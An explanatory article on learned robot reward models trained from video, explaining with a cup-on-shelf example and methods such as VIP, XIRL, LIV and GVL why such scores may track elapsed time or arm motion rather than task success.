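# Robot rewards learned from video that track elapsed time instead of task success

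## What a reward learned from video is supposed to measure

A robotic reward model is a learned function that takes a video of a robot and a description of its task, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and returns a number for how well the task is going. Engineers use these numbers to train robots, choose between candidate actions, sort good recordings from bad ones and detect failures. Most of these models learn from recordings of people or robots completing tasks, where the task progresses as the clip plays. A model can therefore produce a convincing score by tracking how late it is in the clip, or how closely the arm's movement resembles its training data, without detecting whether the cup is on the shelf.

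The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which a machine learning system improves by trial and error. A policy is the rule that chooses the robot's next action from its current camera images and other sensor readings. A demonstration is a recording of a person or robot completing a task, used as training data. A rollout is a recording of one attempt by a policy, successful or not. A reward is a number assigned to a step of a rollout, and the learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the expected total reward per attempt. In *Position*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) define a reward model as one that takes a sequence of camera observations and an instruction and outputs a score for each observation.

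A value function covers the rest of the attempt as well as the present step. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines the value of a state s at step h as the expected total reward from that step to the last step H under a given policy: V(s) = E[r(h) + r(h+1) + … + r(H)]. Because value depends on the policy, it can differ from the progress visible in a video. If a cup slips out of the gripper halfway to the shelf, the task has gone backwards, but the expected total may hardly change for a policy that reliably picks the cup up again. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) makes this point in a survey of 114 methods, which it sorts by what each output measures: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two attempts is better, how much time or reward remains, or several of these together. The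 names used in the literature, such as "reward model", "value model" and "progress model", do not reliably reflect these differences. In the broad sense, a "reward model" is any learned function that scores frames or clips of behaviour for a given task.

### Why the reward comes from video

The traditional alternative is to write the reward by hand. For the cup, that might be the negative distance from cup to shelf, plus a bonus once the cup stands there and the gripper is open. This formula is easy to write, but it needs the cup's position at every step, which a program can read directly only in simulation. In an ordinary room, the robot has to work out the reward from its own sensor readings, and *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes many of the ways of arranging this as manual and tedious. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward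 Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists what earlier projects used: thermal cameras to track liquids, motion capture to track objects, and accelerometers to detect whether a door had opened. Each new task needed its own equipment. Liang and colleagues observe that the effort grows with every task a policy adds, which makes the problem worse for today's general-purpose policies.

People can easily judge the result of a task, but a training run passes through tens or hundreds of thousands of states, too many to label one by one. Singh and colleagues instead trained an image classifier on pictures of finished tasks and had the robot ask a user about 25 to 75 more images per run. Their robot learned to drape cloth, shelve books and push mugs onto a coaster in one to four hours of practice.

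Their classifier was trained to recognize success, but a success signal alone gives a robot little to learn from. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that a signal at the end shows whether the robot completed the task, but not whether a particular action advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier work. A policy that carries the cup to the edge of the shelf and stops gets the same zero reward as one that never touches it. Successes are rare in long tasks, so nearly every attempt early in training may get zero.

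Video can be used to score the steps in between with little human effort. Recordings of completed tasks are plentiful, far more so for people than for robots, and their frames come in order. If later frames of a successful recording are closer to completion, a frame's position in its clip can replace a human judgement of progress, without any annotation. Other methods compare each frame with a picture of the finished task. Zhang and colleagues describe labels from frame order as highly scalable, assuming that progress and time are correlated closely enough.

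### Four quantities a score can follow

A score that climbs smoothly from 0 to 1 over a clip of a robot putting a cup on a shelf could be tracking only elapsed time. A model that receives the whole clip can produce such a score without using the images, because it has the frame count and can output t/T at frame t of a T-frame clip.

The reward could also be tracking familiar motion, meaning robot movement typical of demonstrations, whatever it does to the object. In the cup task, the arm reaches down, closes its gripper, lifts, moves to the shelf, opens the gripper and withdraws. Some methods reward familiarity on purpose. Diffusion Reward, a method covered in the survey *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026), trains a video-generating model on expert recordings and uses the model's negative conditional entropy as the reward. Roughly, the reward is higher when the model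 can confidently predict the kind of video the robot produces. This encourages expert-like behaviour, which is often sensible. But a robot may shelve the cup by an unusual route, and the survey lists valid alternative executions among the things that can change an inferred reward. An arm can also trace the expert's path with nothing in its gripper.

Progress is how much of the change the task requires the robot has achieved, counting only what still holds. It need not rise steadily. In the definition that *Event2Reward* (2026) works with, progress may stay level while the robot stalls and may fall when the scene loses a state that the robot had achieved. What "still holds" means depends on the task. Liang and colleagues, who had to write labelling rules for dozens of tasks, withdraw credit for a placement when something undoes it, if the placement was meant to last. A required action, on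 the other hand, keeps its credit after the robot has moved on. (Pressing a doorbell would be a case of this: the button springs back, and the robot has still done what the instruction required.)

A single image does not always show how far a task has progressed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a robot that must pick up and place several objects. The first and second picks can look nearly identical even though they happen at different points in the task, so a model with no record of earlier steps may give them the same score.

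Success is a yes-or-no measure of whether the scene has reached the required end state, and high progress does not imply it. If the task is to place a cup on a shelf, a robot holding the cup a centimetre above the shelf has made most of the progress but has not succeeded.

### Why clean demonstrations hide the difference

In a clean demonstration, the operator knows the task, makes each movement once and stops when the task is done. Later frames therefore show more of the usual movement and more of the task completed, and the last frame shows success. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that this affects testing, so a model whose output simply rises with time can do well at ordering the frames of a successful clip without responding to the state of the task.

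The same reasoning applies to training. Suppose one function depends only on the clock, another only on the arm's position, and a third on the cup. If all three give the same numbers on every training frame, they have the same training error, which gives no reason to prefer the third. In real demonstrations, progress is uneven even when everything goes right, since completing a subgoal may bring a sudden jump and careful alignment a long plateau. Still, later frames usually show more progress than earlier ones.

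Failed attempts would distinguish the three functions, but the datasets contain few of them. Failures take up robot time and can damage hardware. They also rarely reach public datasets because, as Tian and colleagues complain, researchers build these datasets for imitation learning and deliberately filter out bad behaviour.

A policy acting on its own performs a task less cleanly than a demonstrator. It pauses, fumbles, tries again and sometimes carries on after a mistake. During a pause, time passes but the task doesn't progress. During a retry, the arm returns to an earlier part of its routine, and progress may drop before it recovers. In a failure, the robot may complete the motion without achieving the intended effect. To gauge how common such behavior is, Liang and colleagues assembled 1,117 videos of learned policies running on real robots across 52 tasks. Annotators marked, frame by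 frame, when each task condition became true and when it stopped being true. The researchers used these marks to compute two reference scores, one that keeps credit for every completed action and one that withdraws credit when the task state goes backwards. The final values of the two scores differed in over a third of the executions, and the second score fell at least once in over half.

The steady progress in a demonstration is therefore a poor guide to what policies do, but footage of their rollouts doesn't make the problem obvious either. The same study compared the task state at one-second intervals and found that, excluding intervals with no change, about nine in ten changes were upward. A score that only ever rises therefore gets the direction of most changes right, even on executions that contain setbacks. Most decreases in task state either ended a failed attempt or followed a dropped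 object or a failed release. The rest, which are the most revealing, involved actions that didn't have their intended effect, wrong destinations, or achievements that the robot later lost, so a random sample of rollouts would contain few of them.

*Robometer* (2026) groups failures by how measured progress should respond. Progress should fall sharply after an irreversible failure, such as a drop or a spill. It should level off short of completion when the robot stalls, oscillates or stops early. It should stay low throughout when the robot does something physically plausible that violates the instruction. This last group includes wrong-object failures, in which the robot performs the instructed action on an object the instruction did not name. A reward model can score such a rollout as progress, as Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *CriticHack* when a robot opened the wrong drawer.

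### Four attempts to put a cup on a shelf

An example helps distinguish the four quantities. The instruction is "put the cup on the shelf", and each of four rollouts lasts 100 frames. In rollout A, the robot grasps the cup, carries it to the shelf and sets it down. In B, the cup slips at frame 40, but the robot grasps it again and has it on the shelf by frame 100. In C, the robot drops the cup at frame 60 and completes the usual motion with an empty gripper, opening its fingers over the shelf and withdrawing. In D, the robot reaches the shelf with the cup at frame 60 and hovers there without releasing it until the clip ends.

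All of these have counterparts in real data. Liu and colleagues had operators steer robots through attempts like B ("effective recovery") and C ("error continuation", where the robot continues the rest of the task without correcting its mistake). Liang and colleagues' collection includes a robot wiping with an empty gripper. For D, Tian and colleagues give "the robot grasps the correct object but fails to release" as an example of a common failure in summaries of human evaluators' comments.

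The table compares the scores of three idealised scorers at frame 100 with the true outcome. The time-only scorer returns t/100 and ignores the image. The motion-only scorer returns how far the arm has moved through its usual sequence and ignores the cup. The state-based scorer's output depends on whether the robot is holding the cup, how close the cup is to the shelf, and whether it rests there without being held. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from a real model.

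| Rollout | Time-only | Motion-only | State-based | Success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: clean success | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| B: slip, regrasp, success | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| C: drop, then the usual motion with an empty gripper | 1 | 1 | 0 | no |
| D: reaches the shelf, never releases | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | no |

The time-only scorer gives full marks to anything that lasts 100 frames. The motion-only scorer deducts points from D, where the arm never opens its gripper or withdraws, but not from C, where it does both. The state-based scorer gives C a zero because the cup has fallen back to where it started and the robot is no longer holding it. It gives D 0.8 because only the release is missing, though a different weighting of the steps might give 0.7 or 0.9. That score is high even though D did not succeed, so a user who needs to know about success has to set a threshold above it or check for success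 separately.

All three scorers give rollout B the same final score, but their scores differ earlier in the rollout. When the cup slips at frame 40, the time-only score is 0.40, and it keeps rising through the slip and the regrasp. The state-based score drops and then recovers. The motion-only score does too, but only because the arm has to return to the start of its routine to pick the cup up. Comparing the scores over the whole rollout therefore shows which one tracks only elapsed time.

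The state-based scorer is more idealized than the other two because a real model has to infer the state of the cup from pictures. To score D correctly, the model must distinguish fingers holding a cup from fingers that have just let go, perhaps from across the room and with the gripper in the way. In the collection of Liang and colleagues, over a third of the single camera views gave only partial or insufficient evidence for judging the task. Even a model trained to track the state of the cup can therefore miss the failure in D if its camera does not show the release.

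Playing rollout A backwards reveals the flaw in the time-only scorer. The cup leaves the shelf and returns to where it began, so the state-based score falls from 1 to 0, while the time-only score still climbs from 0 to 1. The motion-only score also falls, because the arm performs its routine in reverse, so this test can't distinguish the motion-only scorer from the state-based one. Only failed rollouts can reveal the motion-only scorer's flaw, and not all of them do. On D, both scorers give 0.8. On C, their scores differ because the arm goes through the whole routine but the cup is not on the shelf. A policy trained on the motion-only score would get no more reward for A than for C.

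## Scoring frames by their distance from a demonstration or goal image

A simple way to score the cup task is to compare the robot's current camera image with a picture of the finished task. Comparing them pixel by pixel works badly because a small camera shift changes nearly every pixel, while moving the cup from the table to the shelf changes only a few.

To score a frame against a goal image, researchers compare the embeddings of the two images. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network, called an encoder, computes from an image. If φ(o) is the embedding of image o, the distance between o and a goal image g is ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists. The encoder's training determines which differences between images affect this distance. An encoder trained to name objects may produce very similar embeddings for a mug on a table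 and the same mug on a shelf, since both pictures show a mug. The encoders described here were trained on video, with losses that use the order or timing of the frames.

### Time-Contrastive Networks: keeping pace with a demonstration

Sermanet, Lynch and colleagues (2017), in *Time-Contrastive Networks*, filmed people pouring liquids with two phones at once. Their loss works on three frames. The anchor a comes from one camera, the positive p shows the same moment from the other camera, and the negative n shows a different moment in the same recording. Training adjusts the encoder f until

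‖f(a) − f(p)‖² + m < ‖f(a) − f(n)‖²,

where m is a fixed margin. The anchor and the positive look different but show the same state of affairs, while the anchor and the negative may look almost alike. To satisfy the inequality, the encoder has to represent something that both cameras can see and that changes over time, such as the tilt of the container or the level of the liquid. A single-camera version takes its positives from within 0.2 seconds of the anchor and its negatives from further away.

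The reward compares the robot's frame at time step t with the frame of one human demonstration at the same time step. With embeddings w(t) for the robot and v(t) for the demonstration, it is

R = −a‖w(t) − v(t)‖² − b√(c + ‖w(t) − v(t)‖²),

where a and b are weights and c is a small constant. The first term matters most when the two frames are far apart, and the second keeps the reward sensitive when they nearly match. The distance thus measures how closely the robot keeps pace with the demonstration.

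The researchers tested this on a robot arm that had to learn to pour beads, given one video of a person pouring liquid. They measured success by weighing the beads in the receiving container, so the measurement did not depend on the learned score. The robot spilled most of its beads at first and poured consistently well after ten rounds of ten attempts. It failed with the other embeddings they tried, including the single-camera version trained on the same footage. With a different demonstration video, learning took 20 rounds. A simulated arm also learned to move plates between dish racks within 100 attempts.

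Under a fixed schedule, the robot in rollout B, the slip and regrasp, loses reward for being late even though it is right to pick the cup up again. While it does so, the demonstration has moved on towards the shelf.

### XIRL: matching events at different speeds

In *XIRL*, Zakka, Zeng and colleagues (2021) similarly objected that time-indexed rewards don't suit tasks that different agents perform at different speeds, or tasks whose steps can be done in several orders. Their demonstrations came from agents with different bodies. A two-armed gripper's demonstrations lasted more than twice as long on average as those of a long stick that could sweep up everything at once.

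XIRL trains its encoder with temporal cycle-consistency, a loss that matches frames between videos without labels. The procedure for one frame is:

1. Take frame t of video i and compute its distance to every frame of video j.
2. Average the embeddings of video j, giving more weight to closer frames. The weights are proportional to exp(−distance²).
3. Compare this average with every frame of video i, weight those frames in the same way, and compute the average frame number μ.
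4. Add (μ − t)² to the loss.

Suppose frame 20 of a fast video matches frame 45 of a slow one. The method then matches frame 45 back to a frame in the fast video, and the loss is the squared difference between that frame's number and 20. The loss is zero if the match is frame 20 and 36 if it is frame 26. Because the loss only compares frame numbers within the same video, frame 20 of one video doesn't have to match frame 20 of another. The encoder learns to recognise events that the demonstrations share.

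The reward then drops the schedule altogether. Zakka and colleagues average the embeddings of the last frames of all demonstrations to get a goal embedding g, and reward each state s with

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ,

where κ is a scaling constant based on the typical distance from a first frame to the goal. If training has worked, this distance measures how far the scene is from the end of the shared sequence of events.

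The main experiment was a two-dimensional simulation in which an agent pushes three objects into a marked zone. For each of four agents, Zakka and colleagues trained the reward on demonstrations from the other three, with 1,000 demonstrations per agent. Policies learned faster with XIRL's reward than with rewards from a single-camera time-contrastive encoder, a classifier of final frames, or an earlier method for matching agents with different bodies. In another experiment, they trained a simulated robot arm with a reward learned from videos of people pushing an object. They did not train a policy on a real robot.

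### R3M: a good encoder can give a poor reward

The methods so far needed videos of the particular task. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022), in *R3M*, trained one encoder for many tasks on Ego4D, a collection of more than 3,500 hours of video of people's everyday activities. The loss has three parts. The first takes frames i, j and k in order from one video, plus a frame x from another video, and minimises

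−log [ e^S(i,j) / (e^S(i,j) + e^S(i,k) + e^S(i,x)) ],

where S is the negative distance between two embeddings. This makes frame i closer to the earlier frame j than to the later frame k. The second part trains an extra network to score whether the change from a video's first frame to a later one completes the written description, with higher scores for later frames and for matching descriptions. The third part penalises large embedding values, to keep the embedding compact.

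R3M's distance therefore reflects which frames occur close together in time, but it need not shrink by a set amount at each step. Nair and colleagues used the embeddings as input to policies trained by behaviour cloning, or copying the demonstrator's actions, and did not propose the distance as a reward. On 12 simulated tasks, R3M raised success by more than 10% over encoders such as CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. With 20 demonstrations per task, a real robot arm learned tasks such as folding a towel and putting lettuce in a pan, and succeeded just over half the time on average.

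Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022) tested R3M's distance as a reward in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training* and found that it performed poorly. They compared R3M with their own encoder, VIP, which they trained on the same Ego4D clips with the same network architecture. VIP was far better as a reward for a planner, but the two were almost equal as inputs for behaviour cloning, with average success of 55.9% for R3M and 53.6% for VIP. An encoder can therefore represent a scene well enough for a policy to act on it even if its distances make a poor reward.

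### VIP: the number of steps left

VIP treats a video clip as an attempt to reach its own last frame. It starts from a reward that needs no labels: r(o, g) = 0 if image o is the goal image g, and −1 otherwise, so each step before the goal subtracts one point. The value of a frame is the sum of future rewards, discounted by a factor γ slightly below 1 so that distant steps count less.

On one video, the values follow directly. The goal frame has value 0. The frame before it has value −1, and each earlier frame has value −1 plus γ times the value of its successor. For a frame k steps before the goal, this gives

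V(k) = −(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ^(k−1)) = −(1 − γ^k)/(1 − γ).

Ma and colleagues used γ = 0.98. The table shows the resulting values and the increase from moving one frame closer to the goal, which is γ^(k−1).

| Steps before the goal, k | Value V(k) | Increase at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | −9.1 | 0.83 |
| 50 | −31.8 | 0.37 |
| 100 | −43.4 | 0.14 |

The formula's only variable is k, so VIP's training target is a temporal distance, a discounted count of the steps left to the goal. If a demonstrator performs the same ending at half speed, a scene that was 10 steps from the goal is 20 steps away, and its target changes from −9.1 to −16.6. An encoder trained on many people working at different speeds can at best learn how long it typically takes to reach the goal from a similar scene.

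#### Learning the value without knowing the actions

A standard algorithm would find these values by learning which actions lead to the goal, but ordinary video does not record the actions of the person's muscles. Ma and colleagues begin with the problem they cannot solve directly: find a policy for human actions that maximises the discounted reward, minus a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour. They then use Fenchel duality, a technique from convex optimisation that replaces a maximisation problem with a companion problem in different variables. Here the companion problem has the value function as its unknown instead of the policy. If the next image always follows with certainty from the current image and action, the actions drop out, leaving

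max over φ, min over V of: (1 − γ)·E[V(o₀; g)] + log E[exp(r(o, g) + γV(o′; g) − V(o; g))].

Here o₀ is the first frame of a clip, and o and o′ are consecutive frames. V is computed from the images' embeddings, and both expectations also average over goals. Every term can be computed from recorded video.

VIP then defines the value as a negative embedding distance, V(o; g) = −‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖, so that it needs no separate network for V. Writing d(o) for the distance from o to the goal, the training loss for frames before the goal becomes

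(1 − γ)·E[d(o₀)] + log E[exp(1 + γd(o′) − d(o))].

(The loss here follows the paper's pseudocode. The loss printed in the paper reverses the signs of the two distances inside the exponential.) The first term reduces the distance from the start of the clip to the goal. The second grows when d(o) is smaller than 1 + γd(o′), so it pushes each frame about one discounted step farther from the goal than the next frame. Starting with a distance of zero at the goal and adding these steps backwards through the clip gives the values in the table. The trained encoder only approximates them, because it uses one set of weights for about 72,000 clips.

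#### The reward and the experiments

The encoder stays fixed while a robot learns. The user supplies a goal image, and the reward for a step is the reduction in distance:

R(o, o′) = ‖φ(o) − φ(g)‖ − ‖φ(o′) − φ(g)‖.

The reward at each step is a progress difference, the change in predicted progress since the previous step, measured here as the decrease in distance to the goal. When these rewards are added up over an attempt, the intermediate distances cancel and the total is the first distance minus the last, so moving away from the goal and back earns nothing extra.

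Ma and colleagues tested VIP in a simulated kitchen, with 12 tasks and three camera positions. A planner tried 32 sequences of actions at a time and favoured those whose last image was closest to the goal. With VIP, it solved about 30% of the tasks, and 44% when it could try more sequences. With the other encoders, more search often lowered success because the planner found images that scored well without advancing the task. Policies trained by trial and error succeeded about 40% of the time with VIP's reward, and never with a reward given only for success.

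On a real arm, the researchers trained a policy to copy recorded actions, giving more weight to those with higher rewards. They compared this with plain behaviour cloning, which weights every action equally. The table gives success rates over ten trials per task.

| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, unweighted | R3M, weighted | R3M, unweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 100% | 50% | 80% | 10% |
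| Push a bottle | 90% | 50% | 70% | 50% |
| Place a toy melon on a plate | 60% | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| Fold a towel | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

With VIP, the weighting helped on every task, and by a wide margin on towel folding, though ten trials is a small sample. An encoder trained with VIP's loss on only the 20 or so demonstrations for each task failed completely, so the large collection of human video mattered too.

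The researchers pointed to smoothness as an explanation for these results. On successful recordings, VIP's distance falls steadily with few interruptions. In their robot videos, about 24% of VIP's steps moved away from the goal, compared with 32% for R3M and 44% for CLIP. Smoothness makes planning easier, but it is weak evidence that a score tracks the task, because a score based only on elapsed time would also fall without interruption.

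### LIV: a goal in words

VIP needs a goal image, so someone has to photograph the finished task or record a demonstration of it. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) adds a second encoder, ψ, that embeds a written instruction in the same space as the images. A user can then score a frame against an instruction such as "put the cup on the shelf".

The loss is VIP's loss for image goals plus a term that matches the last frame g of each video with its description l:

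−log [ e^cos(φ(g), ψ(l)) / E[e^cos(φ(g′), ψ(l))] ],

where cos is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings and g′ ranges over the last frames of the videos in the training batch. This is the loss that CLIP uses for images and captions. It ties the instruction only to the end of the video. The order of the earlier frames comes from VIP's part of the loss, which arranges them by their discounted number of steps from the last frame. Since the last frame and the description end up close together, a frame's similarity to the description should rise as the video approaches its end. Ma and colleagues also show that the caption loss is what VIP's loss becomes, up to a constant, when the goal is text and every video is a still picture of the finished task.

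The LIV researchers began with CLIP's weights and continued training on EpicKitchen, about 90,000 short clips of people working in kitchens, each with a description. LIV could then score videos of robots, although EpicKitchen contains none. The researchers looked for distances that fell steadily in videos of direct progress towards a goal, the same kind of evidence as VIP's smooth curves. They also used LIV's reward to plan robot movements in simulation, where it did better than earlier language-based rewards.

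### Why a single frame cannot reveal the elapsed time

VIP, LIV and XIRL learn from the timing of frames, but they score each image separately against a fixed goal, so they cannot output t/T the way a model that receives a whole clip can. If frames 10 and 90 are identical, they get the same score. A score could depend directly on elapsed time only if the image showed the time, for example on a wall clock.

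In rollout D, the robot hovers at the shelf without releasing the cup. A time-only score climbs from 0.6 to 1 during the wait, while a single-frame score stays level because the picture does not change. Playing a clip backwards gives the same single-frame scores in reverse order, so a single-frame score that rises on a successful video must fall on the reversed one, whatever feature of the image it relies on.

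The time-contrastive reward is a partial exception. Its encoder processes single frames without a clock, but the reward uses a clock to select the demonstration frame. The score still does not rise just because time passes, since a robot that stands still gets less reward as the demonstration moves away from its position.

A single-frame scorer can wrongly give high scores to poses and scenes that usually come late in a demonstration. Near the end of a successful cup demonstration, the arm is beside the shelf, the gripper is open and the cup is standing on the shelf. Each of these features helps to predict how many frames remain, and nothing in VIP's loss gives the cup more weight than the arm. The arm may be easier to learn because it fills more of the image and moves in every clip.

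This matters in rollout C, where the robot drops the cup and finishes the routine with an empty gripper, so the last image matches the goal image except for the cup. Suppose a toy embedding has just two numbers, one for the arm's position in its routine and one for the cup's position. Completing the routine changes the first number by 3, and moving the cup from the table to the shelf changes the second by 1. The starting distance from the goal is √(3² + 1²) ≈ 3.16. At the end of C, only the cup's number differs from the goal, which leaves a distance of 1. The robot has earned 2.16 of the 3.16 points available, or 68% of the reward for a perfect attempt. If the changes were 1 for the arm and 3 for the cup, it would earn only 5%.

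Real embeddings have many more numbers, and no one sets these weights by hand. A test by Sermanet and colleagues gives a rough idea of what one such encoder learned. They matched each frame of a pouring video with its nearest neighbour in another video and checked whether the two frames agreed on several details. The error was 7.8% for whether the hand was touching the pouring container and 31.5% for whether the receiving cup held any liquid, where random matching gave about 48%. The embedding captured the hand's contact far better than the result of the pour. Some of the training videos used opaque cups, which hide the liquid, so the gap may be smaller for an object in plain view.

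The choice of demonstrations also affects the weights. If recordings stop while the arm is still beside the shelf, the encoder can tell the first frame from the last by the arm's pose alone. It has to use the cup if the arm returns to its starting pose by the end of each recording.

### Failed attempts in the original studies and later work

None of these papers systematically measured whether failed rollouts score lower than successful ones, although several used failures. Sermanet and colleagues trained their encoder on about an hour of video. In a third of it, people handled cups and bottles without pouring, for example by tipping them over. The training video therefore included mishaps that clean demonstrations would leave out.

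Zakka and colleagues plotted XIRL's reward on a few unsuccessful attempts and found that it followed the simulator's own reward closely. In one example, a robot arm collided with a drawer instead of opening it, and XIRL still gave partial reward for the approach. The researchers considered this an advantage because the simulator gave none. Partial reward is useful for a policy that has not yet learned to reach the drawer, but this attempt still failed, and a few plotted examples are not enough to show how often the score would rise for movement alone. XIRL also requires every training video to end in success. *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations* (2024) later addressed training on a mix of successful and unsuccessful videos.

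For the drawer task in the VIP study, Ma and colleagues mixed 10 successful demonstrations with 20 failures. Weighting the data by VIP's reward raised the success rate from 50% to 100%, which suggests that the reward picked out useful actions in mixed data. However, they did not report how the failures scored, and the weighting also helped on tasks with no failures in the data. In simulation, they compared VIP's reward with a hand-written one on the planner's attempts. The two correlated strongly from at least one camera position on 8 of the 12 tasks. But the hand-written reward included the error in the robot's pose as well as the object's, so a score that tracked the arm could also have correlated with it. Later work, including the TimeRewarder study, tested VIP directly on failed rollouts.

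Ma and colleagues also point out that VIP's distance from o to g always equals its distance from g to o, even when one direction is much harder. Water, for example, is easy to spill and hard to put back in the cup. A symmetric distance can therefore place a spill close to the goal of having water in the cup, because spilling takes only a few frames. The researchers did not see this harm performance on their tasks.

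Later surveys describe further limits. Zhang and colleagues note that goal images can mislead when the camera angle, the robot's body, an object's appearance or the room's layout changes, so the distance may grow even though the cup is in the right place. Liang and colleagues observe that when a robot backs away to get a better grip, a distance in embedding space can indicate lost progress even if the movement is necessary for the task. They also tested 27 reward models of many kinds and found that scores during an attempt followed the course of the execution more closely than the state of the task.

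Most recent progress models use large vision-language models instead, but work on distances has continued. Among the methods Liang and colleagues survey, SPARTA compares the outlines of tracked objects, and HiRE uses both successful and failed states as reference points. Both respond to changes that a whole-image distance averages out. In rollout C, comparing only the cup's outline would leave out the arm, whose pose can make a whole-image distance score the attempt too highly.

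## Predicting progress from time labels

VIP learns how far a scene is from a goal image. A more direct approach is to train a model to predict how far through its clip a frame comes. For frame t of a clip with T frames, the training target is

g(t) = t/T.

In a 100-frame demonstration of the cup task, frame 40 has the time label 0.40 and the last frame has the time label 1. *Vision Language Models Are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2025) defines the value of a frame in an expert's video as t/T, the frame's number divided by the total number of frames, with 0 for the starting scene and 1 for a scene that meets the goal.

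### Two errors in the label

*UR-VC* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways in which t/T departs from progress. First, t/T keeps rising when the task goes backwards. In one of the paper's recordings, a robot smooths a garment, loses its grip and wrinkles the cloth again, and the label rises throughout. Rollout B, the slip and regrasp, would have the same problem if it were used as a training video. The label would rise from 0.39 at frame 39, when the cup is in the air, to 0.45 at frame 45, when the cup is back on the table.

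The other error is that the same physical state can have different labels in different videos. Suppose one operator grasps the cup at frame 20 of 100, while another spends an extra 60 frames lining up the gripper and grasps it at frame 80 of 160. The two scenes are identical, but their labels are 0.20 and 0.50. This error arises when the extra time falls in one part of the task, as with a pause or a second attempt at a grasp. Doing the whole task at half speed does not cause it, because doubling both t and T leaves t/T unchanged.

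A model given only single images cannot match both labels. If it minimises squared error, its best output for a scene is the average label of the training frames that look like it, which here is 0.35 if the two recordings are equally common. Averaging cancels some of the timing differences, and Zhao and colleagues base their corrected labels on averaging. But they warn that a model may instead fit the differences using incidental cues, such as an object's texture or the speed of movement. For example, if the slow operator always used a blue cup, the model could learn to give blue cups a higher score at the moment of grasping.

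### Why every action gets the same credit

To judge an action, engineers often look at how much the progress score changes over the next h frames. With time labels, this progress difference is

g(t + h) − g(t) = (t + h)/T − t/T = h/T.

The frame number t cancels, so the difference does not depend on when the action happened or what it did. In a 100-frame video with h = 5, the difference is 0.05 whether the robot lifts the cup, lets it slip or waits.

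Zhao and colleagues explain how raw time labels affect a common way of training policies. Engineers rank the recorded frames by progress difference, mark the top 20% as good examples, and later instruct the policy to act as in those examples. With raw time labels, all the frames of one recording tie, and the ranking depends only on the recording's length. Every five frames count as 0.05 progress in a 100-frame video but 0.025 in a 200-frame video, so the ranking selects the shortest videos. Short videos may come from more skilful operators, but the ranking would still keep a fumble in a short recording and discard a clean grasp in a long one.

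This result applies to the labels. A trained model's scores can rise by unequal steps, or fall, if the model bases them on what the images show, but training may not produce such a model.

### Why successful videos cannot separate time from progress

The earlier argument, that training gives no reason to prefer a model that follows the cup over one that follows the clock, rests on four premises:

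1. Every training video ends in success.
2. In these videos, time and progress rise together.
3. The model can work out t/T from its input, for example by counting frames.
4. Training adjusts the model only to bring its outputs closer to the labels on these videos.

A low loss on the training videos, or on new videos of the same kind, therefore doesn't show whether a model tracks elapsed time or progress on the task.

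The loss is slightly lower for a model that tracks elapsed time than for one that tracks task progress. Suppose a demonstrator holds the cup still from frame 40 to frame 60 of 100, with true progress at 0.4. At frame 60, a model that tracks the cup outputs 0.4, but the label is 0.6, so its squared error is 0.04. A model that counts frames outputs 0.6 and has no error. Frames like this one could distinguish the two models, but their labels match elapsed time.

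For the same reason, adding failed videos helps only if their labels reflect what happened instead of elapsed time. With time labels, the last frame of rollout C, where the robot has dropped the cup and opened an empty gripper over the shelf, would get a label of 1.

The argument shows only that a model trained this way can learn to track elapsed time. What a network learns also depends on which features it can pick up most easily, and a network that already recognises cups and shelves may easily learn to use the state of the task instead.

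The third premise fails most often. A model that scores single frames, or pairs of frames without their positions, isn't given the elapsed time, so it has to predict the label from the images. As with the single-frame encoders, its score can't be based on elapsed time but can still be based on familiar motion.

The premise also fails when video lengths vary widely and the model has the elapsed time but not the total length. If half the training videos have 50 frames and half have 200, frame 50 is the end of a short video and a quarter of the way through a long one. The best prediction from the frame number alone is 0.625, the average of 1 and 0.25, which is off by 0.375 in both cases. Visual information about the cup would reduce this error. If the model receives the complete clip, however, it can count the frames and compute t/T exactly, even when lengths vary.

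### GVL: scoring shuffled frames

A vision-language model is a network trained on text and images or video so that it can answer written questions about them. In the study that defines value as t/T, Ma and colleagues tested whether such a model could estimate progress without any training on robots. In their method, Generative Value Learning (GVL), Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro receives a video's frames and a description of the task, then estimates a completion percentage for each frame. It generates the percentages one at a time, using all the frames and its earlier answers, which helps keep the answers consistent.

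The method failed when the frames were in their original order, because the percentages rose steadily for every video, however well or badly the robot performed. The four premises don't directly explain this, since Ma and colleagues had not trained Gemini on time labels. The researchers suggest that vision-language models learn to rely on chronology because their training includes ordered video frames for captioning and question answering.

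They solved this by shuffling the frames. The third image in the input is then equally likely to come from the start, middle or end of the video, so the model can't infer its label from its place in the input. A model that still gave steadily rising percentages would match the true order only by chance. They also gave the model the video's first frame separately as a fixed starting point, because a set of frames can often make sense in either direction. For example, frames of a drawer opening show it closing when reversed.

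Users can also add other shuffled videos to the prompt as worked examples, with t/T as the correct answer for each frame. These examples improved GVL's scores on the hardest tasks, even when they showed different tasks or showed people instead of robots.

To measure performance, Ma and colleagues introduced value-order correlation (VOC), the rank correlation between a model's scores and the true order of the frames in a successful video. A VOC of 1 means the scores put the frames in the right order, 0 means no relation, and −1 means the reverse order. They ran tests on 20 videos from each of 50 datasets in Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of robot recordings, and on 250 tasks performed with two robot arms. GVL had clearly positive VOC on most of the datasets. LIV, the encoder that compares images with written instructions, did no better than chance when the goal was given in words.

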